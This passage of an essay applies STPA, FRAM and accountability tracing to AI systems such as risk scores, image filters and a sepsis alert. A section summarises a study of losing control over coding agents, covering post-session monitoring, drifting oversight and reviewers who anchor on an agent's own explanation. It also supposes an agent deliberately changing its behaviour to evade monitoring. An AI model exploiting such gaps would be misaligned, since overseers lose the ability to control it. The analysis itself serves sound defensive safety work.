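The team reports finding the conflict between the aims in the first steps of STPA, whereas earlier researchers had needed substantial work to find it. This comparison probably overstates the method's advantage, because others had already identified the conflict and the analysts relied on earlier research for much of what they knew, including the finding that only 11 per cent of patients with the top 1 per cent of scores were true positives.

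The second system was facial recognition for police investigations. The analysts separated losses that one person suffers, such as a job missed because of a wrongful arrest, from losses that only show up across society, such as wrongful convictions concentrated in one population. One reason to separate them is scale. A search that is right 99.9 per cent of the time seems safe to any one person, but if police ran it on each of New York City's 5.4 million adults, it would misidentify about 5,400.

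The team found 21 hazards and 32 unsafe control actions. It treated the developers' decisions as control actions, including the decision to define social and ethical measures of success. If the developers never define these measures, an investigator may trust a match too much, and the police may obtain a warrant for someone who merely looks like the suspect.

In *E-LENS*, Zhou and Chen (2025) start from the ethical requirements of an AI system's users. In their example, a tool that shortlists job applicants should not favour one gender and should make its decisions transparent. They rename STPA's terms, so unsafe control actions become "unethical AI actions", such as giving a wrong explanation. They then derive requirements that a validator can check, for instance that the tool must display how faithful its explanations are.

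This gives developers something to test. But several of the "ethical losses" are missing paperwork, such as documentation of how the developers trained the algorithm. In ordinary STPA, that would be a hazard or a cause, and the loss would be a wrongly rejected applicant's fair chance at a job.

### Deadlines, workload and English captions

The text-to-image case is the fullest example of social causes. Rismani and colleagues interviewed people who develop such models and artists who use them. The interviews pointed to three groups that shape the training data: software engineers who prepare it, responsible-AI practitioners who advise on what it should contain, and lawyers who advise on privacy and intellectual property. Little information about this work is public, so the analysts took the processing steps from the documentation of one model, Parti.

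The control structure for data processing contains a responsible-AI team, a product team and an automated filter. The responsible-AI team sets requirements for the filtering and for the properties of the dataset. The product team designs new filters and chooses their thresholds. From these four control actions, the analysts derived 22 unsafe ones. Here are two routes from a social cause to a loss:

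| | An overloaded team | A filter centred on English |
|---|---|---|
| Loss scenario | The responsible-AI team has too many reviews to do at once | The product team did not explain who would use the model, so the responsible-AI team fell back on generic guidelines |
| Unsafe control action | The responsible-AI team provides the filtering requirements too late, and the product team goes ahead with old filters | The product team chooses a threshold that removes too much non-English material |
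| Hazard | H2: the training data contain harmful content | H3: the training data lack diverse representation |
| Losses | Diversity, accessibility, reputation | Creativity, diversity, accessibility, reputation |

Neither column involves a software malfunction. In the first, the cause is workload. An interviewer might hear complaints that the team is overworked but have nowhere to record them. STPA lists lateness as one way a control action can be unsafe, so an analyst working through the list has to ask what happens when the requirements arrive late. The answer links the complaint to a hazard and to losses the company has said it wants to avoid.

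Haste is a familiar cause of accidents outside AI. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) compares AI development with past disasters and lists constant haste as one of the recurring conditions. At Chernobyl, the operators delayed a safety test until late at night so that the plant could keep supplying electricity to factories that had production quotas to meet. The late shift did not recognise the hazardous condition that resulted.

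In the second column, the filter works as designed. Loosening it would bring back some of the missing material but also let harmful content through, so the product team has to weigh H2 against H3. The analysts also noted that filters based on English words could affect how vocabulary changes, a hazard they had not seen described before.

In the part of the case about artists, the consequences reach an identifiable person, a filmmaker who uses the image model to make a storyboard for a client. The analysts examined three control actions and found nine ways these could be unsafe. The actions were that the client states the goals and audience, the filmmaker writes prompts, and a message goes to the viewer. A client who leaves the goals vague may get a storyboard that misses the point, which damages the filmmaker's reputation. A filmmaker from a marginalised background may get worse images than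 others because the training data were biased, which leads to losses of diversity and accessibility.

Rismani and colleagues point out that STPA was not designed to look for social and ethical risks, and in this case they followed its steps without altering them. This is some evidence that the ordinary method can handle such risks. But they had also interviewed people whose job is to think about these risks, and the interviews may have contributed as much as the method did.

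In the insulin program, the analysts drew a boundary around the working pump and found 17 unsafe control actions inside it, none of which directly involved a social or ethical risk. They found such a risk only when they drew a boundary around the design of the algorithm. A narrow training environment could leave out underrepresented groups, and patients from those groups might then get the wrong dose.

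### Why the losses come first

Company policies and informal conversations among a few invited people now mostly determine which harms AI developers try to prevent. Outsiders may never learn which harms they left out. Rismani and colleagues argue that listing the losses first is better because others can then see and challenge omissions, though they accept that no method can force an analyst to be exhaustive.

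In STPA, every hazard must link to a loss, so a harm that is missing from the list of losses has no proper place in any later step. The list is short, uses everyday words and comes before the technical work, so a nurse or a defendant's lawyer can read it, notice what is missing and say so while changes are still easy to make.

The COMPAS list has entries for the company's reputation and the judge's credibility, but none for people whom a defendant with too low a score might injure after release. Yet one of the hazards is that the model predicts reoffending inaccurately. A reader can quickly spot this omission, whereas someone told only that a model passed a fairness test can't tell which other harms the testers considered.

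Shortening a list of harms can hide some of them again. In *Concrete Safety for ML Problems*, the long list for the drug score includes survivors of sexual assault, people with an arrest record and poor patients among the people the score might treat unfairly. The short list has only general headings for disparity, so a survivor reading it could not tell whether anyone had considered survivors. PHASE's limit of ten losses creates the same problem. Analysts can reduce it by also publishing the long list, as this team did.

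### Whose values count

People outside the team can challenge an omission only if they see the list and the analysts have to respond. DeVrio, Eslami and Holstein (2024) observe in *Building, Shifting, & Employing Power* that people with power over algorithmic systems rarely consult those the systems directly harm.

The storyboard case raises the same worry. Artists, engineers and responsible-AI practitioners supplied its list of losses. The analysts recognised that image models can produce sexual images of people without their consent, but the list includes no loss to the person depicted. When they studied how the image model works with its filters, they linked adult content to losses of diversity, accessibility, quality and reputation.

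The recruitment tool raises a similar problem. Zhou and Chen define users as those who rely on an AI system to inform their decisions, which here means the employer. A job applicant seems to belong only to the general public, which they leave out of their model of who depends on whom.

Rismani and colleagues concede that the analysts' values affect the result, and that the method is flexible enough for a careless analyst to leave people out. They recommend using taxonomies, regulations and participatory research to draw up the list, and having several analysts with different backgrounds compare their results. The taxonomy could have helped with the storyboards, because considering interpersonal harm, one of its five categories, would have given an analyst a reason to ask about the people in the pictures. Working with a sociologist can also help. *Concrete Safety for ML Problems* credits the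 team's sociologist with improving both analyses, although the sociologist was a member only for the first.

Consultation can also be superficial. Kroll and colleagues cite a study of the US AI industry in which companies mostly gathered commercially relevant concerns, began consulting late in development and rarely included affected people who were not users. A critic inside the company may also achieve little without independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and influence over decisions. Kroll and colleagues give a more hopeful example in ORES, a Wikipedia project whose community members could test early models, adjust settings and relabel the training data. The equivalent in a hazard analysis would be an outsider who could add a loss to the list. PHASE recommends participation but doesn't give anyone that power.

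### Collaboration and influence

Many interactions between people are neither commands nor reports, and Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that control and feedback describe collaborative decisions and social influence poorly. In the storyboard case, they treat sending a message to the viewer as a control action. This fails the test in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, because a video has no authority over the people who watch it. The relationship between the client and the filmmaker is also hard to describe as control and feedback, because the client gives the instructions but a good storyboard may change what the client wants.

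This affects what analysts find, because only control actions go through step 3. In the sepsis case, analysts don't have to ask what happens if the physician's advice to the data scientist is wrong, late or missing, though they would have to if it were a command. They may still catch the problem in step 4, but the method gives them less help there.

A defender of STPA can reply that analysts need to find missing constraints, not describe a working relationship in full. Some kinds of influence also fit the control loop quite well. For example, a doctor may drop a patient with a high drug score without being ordered to, because the doctor's own total acts as feedback that changes the doctor's belief about the risk of treating that patient.

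The diagram can't show how much influence a message has. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a few engineers warned repeatedly about launching in such cold weather. Kroll and colleagues recount that pressures at NASA and its contractor kept those warnings from controlling the decision. A control structure for the launch could have correctly included an upward arrow from the engineers to the managers. To write the scenario in which managers receive the warning and launch anyway, an analyst would have to know a good deal about the organisation that the diagram doesn't show.

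### Harms outside the frame

Kroll and colleagues favour using STAMP for AI systems, but they insist that an analysis is valid only within its own frame, where analysts substitute workable proxies for the things that matter. A more detailed frame increases the risk that people will take a completed analysis as proof that the system is safe. Kroll and colleagues also ask whether the language of safety engineering limits the "rich, thick view" of social harms that activists, researchers and policymakers want, but they leave the question open.

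In the COMPAS example, a loss of justice can come from a judge who misunderstands the score, data that leave out a racial group, or a model that predicts badly. Even if Northpointe and the courts fixed all of these problems, a defendant might still object that no court should sentence a person based on what similar people have done. No hazard in the example covers this objection, because all three boundaries are drawn on the assumption that the court will use a score.

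STPA allows an analyst to add the hazard that a criminal sentence depends on a prediction, and the resulting constraint could be that judges must not see the score before sentencing. The facial-recognition analysis partly does this, since its losses include a surveillance state and its hazards include unauthorised or unethical uses such as surveillance. But the analyst and whoever pays for the analysis must be willing to question the system's purpose. Even then, two people who both want to prevent a loss of justice may disagree about whether a particular sentence was just, and STPA has no step for resolving that disagreement.

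Kroll and colleagues want to open the definitions to democratic discussion. Their model is Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed*, a 1965 book about the American car industry. Carmakers at the time described safety as a matter of engineering, education and enforcement, but by engineering they meant the design of roads, not cars. Nader insisted on counting losses that the industry had dismissed, such as injuries to pedestrians and the "second collision", in which the occupants hit the inside of their own car. Once people accepted these as losses, carmakers had to answer for the design of their cars. Nader had to work out for himself what the industry had left out. A published list of losses would spare later critics that work, though it would not oblige manufacturers to respond to them.

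## How small problems combine into a hazard

After listing the losses, analysts look for the hazards that lead to them. Some are *accumulated hazards*, which several problems produce jointly even though each problem looks tolerable alone. Rismani and colleagues count detecting such hazards among the main benefits of PHASE. One of their examples is a harm caused by a gap in the training data combined with a user's misunderstanding.

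The Mars Polar Lander crashed because a false signal from the legs combined with software that started early and a gap in the requirements. If any one of these had been different, the engines would have kept firing until the craft landed.

An accumulated hazard differs from a single failure, a cascade and gradual drift. Here is an invented example of each for the sepsis alert:

| Type | How the danger arises | Example |
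|---|---|---|
| Single failure | One fault is enough | A monitor loses an infant's signal, and the alert stays silent |
| Cascade | One failure triggers the next | A loose sensor causes a run of false alarms, a nurse mutes the alert, and nobody hears a later, correct alarm |
| Gradual drift | One condition gets worse in small steps | The hospital raises the alarm threshold slightly every few months to reduce false alarms |
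| Accumulated hazard | Separate problems add up | The training data include few infants with heart defects, the threshold is a little high, and a new physician takes silence to mean that an infant is well |

These types of problem also need different remedies. A hospital can repair a faulty monitor, stop a cascade at any step, and detect drift by comparing today's threshold with the original one. To fix an accumulated hazard, it may have to ask a team to change something that already meets that team's own standard. The types also overlap, since several controls can each drift a little until the changes add up to a hazard.

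### Why separate audits can all pass

Suppose a hospital has different auditors check the alert's data, model and display, and they find that the labels are correct, the model is accurate enough and physicians can read the alarm. The alert could pass all these audits and still contribute to a death, because nobody examined what a physician does when an infant looks slightly unwell and there is no alarm. Rismani and colleagues similarly argue that an auditor may find a model's fairness or accuracy acceptable while physicians trust the model too much or misread it.

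Auditors also make assumptions about the parts they do not examine. An auditor checking a filter on users' prompts may accept a few misses because a second filter will screen the images, while an auditor checking the image filter may do the same because the prompt filter has already removed most of the bad requests. Each judgement is reasonable only if the other filter works as expected.

A control structure can expose these dependencies. The easiest sign to spot is a missing upward arrow, which means that feedback is missing. In PHASE's case studies, model developers often use a dataset that another group collected and processed at a different time, with no feedback between the two groups. The developers then don't know what the other group filtered out, and that group doesn't learn about the problems caused by gaps in the data.

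Conflicting process models are harder to see because each one looks sensible on its own. A product team may assume its filters are up to date, while the team that maintains them assumes the product still has the same users as last year. An analyst who writes the two assumptions side by side can see that both teams would be wrong if the users changed.

An analyst can also use the hazard labels from step 3 to sort the unsafe control actions by hazard instead of by team. If several teams appear under the same hazard, their mistakes may combine to cause it.

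### A prompt filter, an image model and an output filter

The text-to-image case includes an analysis of how a company builds an image model into a public demo. In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani and colleagues note that such demos often contain at least three kinds of model: a filter that screens the user's prompt, the image model itself, and a filter that screens the finished image. Their analysis assumes one filter at each end, both looking for adult content. It has three hazards:

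- H1: the system creates an image that does not match the prompt.
- H2: the system cannot generate an image.
- H3: the system generates an unsafe image, for example one with adult content.

The control structure has six control actions. The responsible-AI team designs both filters and sets their thresholds, which makes four. The product team sets the image model's design parameters and the limits on what it may generate. From these six, the analysts derived 16 unsafe control actions. They published eight, of which five lead to H3:

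- The responsible-AI team leaves an old threshold on the prompt filter.
- It sets an unsuitable threshold on the prompt filter.
- It delivers a new prompt filter too late for the launch.
- It leaves an old threshold on the output filter.
- It delivers a new output filter too late for the launch.

The loss scenarios describe how these mistakes could happen. A team may reuse a threshold that suited a different product because the team has little time, doesn't know who owns the setting, or lacks the technical knowledge to change it. A review backlog may delay new filters, just as one could delay the requirements for the training data. The analysts also found that the product team gets no feedback from the output filter. The team tunes the image model without seeing what the filter blocks, so it may set the wrong limits on the model.

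Rismani and colleagues list these problems separately and do not calculate their joint effect. Invented figures can illustrate it. Suppose that each day users send the demo 10,000 requests for adult images, and the company tolerates at most 30 such images reaching users. As designed, the prompt filter stops 98 per cent of the requests, the model turns half of the rest into adult images, and the output filter stops 95 per cent of those.

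The reused threshold then lowers the prompt filter's success rate to 90 per cent. The new output filter is not ready for the launch, so the old one stays in use, and it stops only 80 per cent of adult images from the new model. The product team, which cannot see what the output filter blocks, tunes the model for image quality, and the model now produces an adult image for 80 per cent of the requests that reach it.

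| Situation | Requests that reach the model | Adult images it makes | Adult images that reach users |
|---|---|---|---|
| As designed | 200 | 100 | 5 |
| Reused prompt threshold only | 1,000 | 500 | 25 |
| Model tuned without feedback only | 200 | 160 | 8 |
| Late output filter only | 200 | 100 | 20 |
| All three | 1,000 | 800 | 160 |

Each change alone leaves the daily total below 30, so an auditor who examined only that change would have no reason to object. Together, the three changes raise the total to 160. Their effects multiply because each stage works on whatever the previous stage let through. If the increases only added up, the total would be 43.

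Even this calculation assumes that the filters make mistakes independently. In the case study, one busy team maintains both, so a backlog could leave both out of date at once. A new slang term might also get past the prompt filter and lead to a kind of image that was rare in the output filter's training data.

The missing feedback does further damage by hiding the change. As designed, the output filter blocks 95 images a day. With all three problems it blocks 640, and a product team that saw this number would know at once that something was wrong. An analyst could add the constraint that *the product team must receive a daily count of blocked images and review the model's settings whenever the count passes a stated level.*

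The company could also discover the problem by testing the whole demo from prompt to image, and it would be wise to do so. But it would have to repeat the test after every change, and it could not tell from a bad result alone which team should act. Such a test is also much harder to arrange for the sepsis alert, because the outcome depends on what physicians do over many shifts.

Rismani and colleagues applied FMEA to the same three models, treating each as a separate subsystem, and found 14 ways they could fail. In FMEA, the analyst scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three scores. An outdated prompt filter scored 294 out of a possible 1,000. FMEA also revealed this problem, but that score would be the same whether or not the output filter was out of date too.

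### How safety margins shrink over time

In the image example, one launch introduced all three problems, but small problems can also build up over years. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), by the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, gives an influential account of how this happens. Rasmussen pictures people at work as moving around in a space with limits on several sides. The company fails if they spend too much, they can't keep going if they work too hard, and they have an accident if they cut too many corners.

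Managers push workers to avoid financial failure, and workers try to avoid overwork by saving effort. Both pressures move them closer to an accident. Workers also vary how they do a job from day to day, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules, and this helps them find cheaper and easier ways of working. He thinks they will very likely move steadily towards the limit of safe performance.

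Small problems can combine into a hazard without anyone being reckless. Rasmussen observes that people practically never follow instructions to the letter, because whoever wrote them could not foresee every local condition. Civil servants who strike by "working to rule" disrupt the work just by following their instructions exactly.

His main example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. The shipyard had added heavy equipment, truck companies routinely exceeded their load limits, and passenger managers let too many people on board, all of which made the ship less stable. Other managers in the company moved the ship to the Zeebrugge route and put its crew under time pressure, and the docking procedure changed. People in different departments were each trying to save money, and none of them could see how all these decisions combined.

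Backup defences can make the danger harder to notice. When one defence weakens, nothing visible happens as long as the others hold, so how far one person can safely go depends on how much other people have already weakened the other defences. In the image demo, the responsible-AI team could loosen the prompt filter and hear only from artists who were pleased that more of their prompts worked. Rasmussen concludes that such defences are likely to decay when pressure to cut costs dominates. If investigators then remove the event that set off an accident, another event will probably set off the next one.

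He is doubtful about simply widening the safety margin, because people tend to adapt and use up the extra room. Safety campaigns help only while someone keeps them going. He prefers to make the limit visible to the people working near it and let them practise dealing with it. The daily count of blocked images would do something like this for the product team.

Rasmussen's evidence comes largely from investigations of disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl. Such investigations leave out organisations that faced the same pressures but never had an accident. The evidence therefore supports the claim that drift preceded these accidents, but it can't be used to estimate how often drift leads to an accident.

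### When a warning sign becomes normal

People who have drifted towards a limit may also come to believe they are still a safe distance from it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), describes how this happened at NASA before the space shuttle Challenger exploded. She calls the launch a mistake that followed "an incremental descent into poor judgment", and rejects the view that managers knowingly broke the rules.

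The mistake concerned the O-rings, rubber rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas had eroded them on earlier flights. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers added a heat-resistant putty, and that NASA came to treat the problem as an acceptable risk because the shuttle kept returning safely. Vaughan, quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, writes that "no one was playing 'Russian roulette'". Engineering analysis and later successful flights had convinced engineers and managers that it was safe to fly.

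Vaughan calls this process the *normalisation of deviance*. Departures from a norm become so established in an organisation that its members stop seeing them as departures. At NASA, each cycle began with a sign of danger. Officials acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. The next time engineers found erosion, they could compare it with the amount already accepted instead of with the original standard.

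An organisation that treated every surprise as a reason to stop would never fly. A safe return is evidence, but mainly about flights in similar conditions. The engineers who warned about the cold before the last launch did not have enough data to persuade the managers.

Normalisation of deviance can involve a single problem, such as a seal that gets steadily worse until it fails, so it does not by itself amount to an accumulated hazard. AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a US health agency's summary of Vaughan's book, lists another cause she identified at NASA, which was that knowledge was scattered among separate groups that tended towards secrecy. The managers therefore faced a cold morning with a seal whose damage they had learned to accept and with relevant knowledge spread across the organisation.

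### Looking for combinations with FRAM

Analysts can look for such combinations in advance with the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel set out in a 2012 book. They use it to work out how ordinary variation in people's work could add up to a bad outcome even if nothing fails.

The analysts first divide the work into functions, which are activities such as reviewing code. Each function has up to six aspects: its input, its output, the conditions that must hold before it starts, the resources it uses up, whatever regulates it, and its time limits. If one function's output serves as any other aspect of another function, such as its input or a resource, the analysts draw a line between the two. They then consider how much each output normally varies in quality and timing, and what would happen if several were only just acceptable at the same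 moment. Hollnagel calls the combined effect "resonance".

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied FRAM to coding agents (AI systems that write and run code) at a generic AI company. They studied loss of control, which they define as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt AI's changes to the company's code and infrastructure in time to prevent serious harm. They based the company on regulations, published research and AI developers' public documents, and assumed that it already monitored its agents, reviewed their code and restricted what they could do.

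The study also used STPA and a method called STECA, which checks whether an organisation's plans describe complete control loops. Using STECA, the researchers found several control actions that the public documents don't assign to anyone.

The FRAM model has six functions. A developer gives the agent a task and submits the result; the agent writes and runs code; automated checks and a human reviewer determine whether the code is accepted; and a monitoring system scores the agent's activity for risk. In the background, other staff provide the computing infrastructure and set the company's policies.

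The decision to accept code depends on the developer, the agent, the monitoring system and the policies. The monitoring system scores the agent's work only after a session ends, so the code may already be in use when the score arrives. The same policies affect the developer, the agent, the reviewer and the monitoring system.

Carlucci and colleagues derived four patterns from these connections. In *correlated control drift*, staff relax several controls for the same reasons, such as pressure to work faster or fatigue from false alerts. They grant more exceptions to the agent's permissions, delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave the review process unchanged as the amount of code grows. Each step is reasonable, but all of them weaken oversight. In a *model swap discontinuity*, the company upgrades the agent overnight while the monitoring remains tuned to the old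 one, much as the image demo kept an old threshold.

The other two patterns make the checks less independent. *Codebase saturation* occurs as the agent writes more of the company's code, tests and documentation. Reviewers use this material to judge what is normal, so the agent's systematic errors can become part of the standard they apply to its later work. In *rationale-anchored review*, a reviewer reads the agent's explanation with its code and checks whether the two match, instead of judging the code independently. Even a careful reviewer with plenty of time could do this.

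Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and did not observe any of these patterns in a company. This is a particular weakness for FRAM, which is meant for studying how people actually work, because public documents mostly describe how a company intends the work to go. The researchers also used a large language model to help find the connections and suggest patterns, and they regard the results as candidates, not a complete list. They rejected two early ideas, one because the assumed controls made it unrealistic and the other because it amounted to ordinary management of software quality. A company would need records of its own operations to find out whether the remaining four occur, and the researchers propose some measurements it could keep.

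### Whether STPA misses combinations

In step 3 of STPA, analysts examine control actions one at a time, so one objection is that they will miss hazards that arise only from combinations. The 16 unsafe control actions in the image demo form 120 pairs and 560 groups of three, and STPA has no step for deciding which of these to examine.

Under STPA's worst-case rule, analysts write a constraint against every unsafe control action, whatever backups exist. If every constraint holds, no small problems are left to combine. This works for the microwave oven but not for the image demo, because constraints on a learned filter, like those on the sepsis alert, have to allow some errors. The prompt filter could stop the required 90 per cent of bad requests, and the output filter the required 80 per cent of adult images, while 160 images still reached users. The company would have to start from its limit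 of 30 images and work out the allowed error rates together.

Analysts can also include one team's situation in the context of another team's unsafe control action, as in "the responsible-AI team does not update the prompt filter's threshold when the output filter is also out of date [H3]". Sorting the actions by hazard makes the search for combinations manageable, since the five published actions that lead to H3 form only ten pairs and ten groups of three. But the analysts have to think of doing this themselves.

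The general loss scenarios in Carlucci and colleagues' STPA results include the normalisation of deviance, people who each assume that somebody else is dealing with a problem, and code that is safe in isolation but creates a weakness when combined with existing code. STPA can therefore accommodate such causes, but the researchers link the scenario about combined code to only one unsafe control action, in which the agent fails to write the code a developer asked for. This is an odd match because the danger comes from code that the agent did write, and it suggests that combinations fit awkwardly into a list of separate actions.

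FRAM adds most to STPA for correlated drift. An STPA analyst might record a relaxed permission, a deleted monitoring rule and an overworked reviewer under three different control actions. A FRAM analyst starts from the connections and can see that the same policies led to all three. FRAM adds less for a model swap. An STPA analyst could record that as an ordinary unsafe control action, in which the company puts a new model into use before adjusting the monitoring.

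FRAM also depends on assumptions that may not hold for AI. It treats variation as the result of people and systems doing their best in imperfect conditions, so an agent that deliberately changed its behaviour to avoid monitoring would fall outside its scope. FRAM normally assumes that technology varies little, which Carlucci and colleagues could not assume for the coding agent. They had also classed the company's policies as a stable background condition, but had to let them change to describe correlated drift.

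Neither method would have produced the figure of 160 images, because both show which parts affect one another but not by how much. Carlucci and colleagues recommend using FRAM after STPA to check whether the hazards already found could also develop through everyday work. They ran the two methods in parallel themselves and have not tested that order.

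## Tracing a harm back to those who could have prevented it

When several small mistakes combine to cause a patient's death, everyone involved can truthfully say that their mistake alone would have done no harm. To prevent another death, the hospital still has to work out who could have acted and what each of them should now change.

Rismani and colleagues say one of the main benefits of PHASE is that it helps people trace a harm to those who could have prevented it. They report that people who work on responsible AI are frustrated by having no systematic method for connecting a particular harm with ways to reduce it. These connections are easy to lose when a system's builders work in different institutions.

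*Traceability* means being able to follow recorded links from a harm to its possible causes and back. The labels in an STPA are such links. An *accountability chain* runs from a loss through hazards, unsafe control actions and loss scenarios to accountable actors. An *accountable actor* is a person, team or organisation that holds a control action that could prevent the harm and must answer for its use.

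### Five meanings of "responsible"

People use the word "responsible" for several different things. Suppose a technician updates the software on a ward's monitors, and the readings that reach the sepsis alert are now an hour old. An infant develops sepsis, the alarm comes an hour late, and the infant dies. In this invented case, five questions have five different answers:

- Who caused the harm? The technician helped cause it, because the update delayed the alarm.
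- Who was able to prevent it? The alert's developers were, because they could have made the alert reject old readings.
- Who had the job of preventing it? The hospital's procedures require the database manager to test every update, and the manager skipped the test.
- Who deserves blame? Perhaps the hospital's directors, if they had repeatedly refused to give the manager time for testing.
- Who is legally liable? A court might order the hospital to pay damages for its employee's mistake.

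An analyst can use STPA to investigate the first three questions. Loss scenarios describe causes, control actions show who was able to do what, and the control structure can list each controller's assigned duties. STPA has no step for judging blame, which depends on people's intentions and excuses, or liability, which depends on the law.

It is useful to compare who could have prevented a harm with who was assigned to prevent it. Here the developers could easily have prevented the death, but nobody had asked them to. The hospital can fix that by giving them the job, whatever it decides about blame.

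### Tracing one misdiagnosis

Suppose physicians use the sepsis alert as an optional aid, and one of them wrongly decides that an infant is well. This example is also hypothetical, because physicians were not yet using the real alert.

The infant's death (L-1) follows from a late diagnosis (H-3). The unsafe control action is that the physician does not order a blood culture when the infant is developing sepsis [H-3]. These steps are the same whatever went wrong, but the rest of the trace depends on why the physician did not order the culture. Rismani and colleagues describe how the cause could lie in data collection, in the model or in clinical use, and how each would appear in the control structure.

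If the cause is in data collection, the training data may lack some disturbance that is common on the ward. For example, the data team might have cleaned the dataset by deleting all readings from loose sensors. The model would then never have learned to recognise a sick infant from such readings. An analyst would find that feedback was missing between the people who prepared the data and those who trained the model.

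If the cause is in the model, the training may have been inadequate even though the data was good enough. The developers may have tuned for overall accuracy, for example, and produced a model that gives low scores to infants whose illness begins slowly. An analyst would record this as an inadequate control algorithm (the rule a controller uses to decide what to do).

If the cause is in clinical use, the alarm may have sounded in time but the physician mistook it for a routine reminder, which is a faulty process model.

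An investigator could first check whether the alarm sounded in time. If it did, the cause is probably clinical use. If it did not, the investigator could check whether the training data included infants with similar readings. If it included none, the likely cause is the data; otherwise, the likely cause is the model.

The alert's log would show whether the alarm sounded, but working out whether the data or the model was at fault takes more work. Adding the missing infants to the training data might not have changed the prediction, so the developers would have to retrain the model with such cases and run it on this infant's readings. Retraining is quick for a logistic regression, but may cost too much for a large image model.

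A trace that leads to clinical use should continue past the physician. Rismani and colleagues mention alerts that give no guidance on what to do or that fit badly into the ward's routine, and they suggest improving physicians' training. If the diagram leaves out the people who designed the display or decided how much training to give, the analyst has to add them.

Two of these causes can also act together. Suppose a sensor works loose, the alert doesn't sound because of the gap in the data, and the physician takes this to mean the risk is low. Better data would have triggered the alert, and even without it, a physician who understood the alert better would have examined the infant and ordered the culture. This loss scenario therefore traces back to two actors, either of whom could have prevented the loss. Under STPA's worst-case rule, neither can assume the other will act correctly.

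An analyst can then derive a safety constraint from each scenario:

| Loss scenario | Accountable actor | Safety constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The data team deleted readings from loose sensors | Data processing team | The team must tell the model's developers about every kind of reading it removes |
| The developers tuned the model for overall accuracy | Development team | The alert must detect a stated share of cases that begin slowly |
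| The physician took the alarm for a routine reminder | Hospital management | Management must not introduce the alert on a ward until its physicians can explain what an alarm means |
| The data gap and the physician's trust in silence acted together | Development team and hospital management | The alert must show when it has no usable reading, and management must have a physician examine the infant whenever it does |

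### Whether an actor could have acted

An actor may appear in such a table and still have had no real chance to prevent the harm. Rismani and colleagues list four conditions that a controller has to meet:

1. It has a goal, including the limits it must respect.
2. It has actions available that can steer the process towards the goal.
3. It can observe the process well enough, and soon enough, to choose an action.
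4. It has an adequate model of the process and of how its own actions affect it.

They present these as part of the description of a controller, but the list can also be used to test whether an actor could have acted. The physician in the joint case had the goal of treating sepsis early and could order a blood culture at any time. Observation was poorer, because the physician could examine the infant but did not know that the sensor was loose. The physician's model was also wrong, because the physician took silence to mean safety.

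The data team could also have acted by keeping the readings it deleted. But it got no feedback from the ward and did not know how often sensors worked loose there.

If the physician and the data team are both cleared because a condition is missing, the analyst should still ask who could have supplied it. The analyst can trace the physician's faulty model to whoever was in charge of training, and the data team's ignorance to whoever set up the project without regular contact with the ward.

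An actor may also lack information because it never looked. A hospital that stores its alarm logs but never reads them can hardly claim that it did not know about the missed cases. The test therefore has to cover what an actor could have found out with reasonable effort, though people may disagree about how much effort is reasonable.

### The argument for making them answer

The case for holding these actors accountable rests on three premises:

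1. The harm came through a hazard that adequate control could have prevented.
2. Some person, team or organisation held that control.
3. Anyone who holds a control, and has the authority, means and information to use it, should answer for how they use it.

If all three premises are true, and the holder had that authority, means and information, it should answer for its part in the harm. Each premise is open to dispute.

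Hindsight makes prevention look easier than it was, because people who know the outcome can nearly always find a decision that would have avoided it. The sepsis alert also misses some infants even when it works as intended, because catching more of them would mean more false alarms.

An analysis written before the accident helps guard against hindsight bias, because it shows which hazards the team had foreseen and which constraints it had accepted. When a missed case falls within an accepted error rate, the control to examine is the choice of that rate. Whoever chose the rate can be asked to justify it as a policy that affects many infants, but their connection to this particular death is weaker.

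The premise that someone held the control fails if nobody clearly did. It is also hard to apply when the immediate controller is software, which cannot answer for its actions or decide to do better. But software is also a controlled process, so the analyst can move up the control diagram to the people who decided how it would behave and where to use it.

A harm can be traced back to the people who could have prevented it only if they appear in the control structure diagram. PHASE's analysis of the sepsis alert in clinical use leaves out nurses and parents for simplicity, and hospital management is also missing. If an organisation intends to use a control structure for accountability, the people named in it should be able to dispute it and point out who is missing.

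The premise about answering for a harm is the most open to dispute, because the ability to prevent a harm does not by itself create a duty to do so. A visitor who notices a loose sensor could call a nurse, but the hospital cannot reasonably demand an explanation from a visitor who did not. The premise therefore includes authority as well as means and information.

It is fair to make people answer for decisions that were reasonable at the time, though a manager might object to this. Answering for a decision means explaining it and changing whatever needs to change, and people can do both without deserving blame. Anyone who wants to punish a person or organisation needs a separate argument that they were at fault, because an accountability chain does not establish fault.

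### The Uber crash in Tempe

This argument is harder to sustain for a real accident. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, and an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency, investigated the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a second-by-second record. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at various times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the classification changed, it stopped using her earlier positions. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing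 outside a crosswalk. As a result, it repeatedly failed to predict her path.

The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to then wait one second before braking, because a false alarm could make the car brake or swerve violently. The operator, Vasquez, was supposed to take over during that second, but the system didn't alert her until it had passed, 0.2 seconds before the impact. She had looked up from the centre console only about a second before the car struck Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

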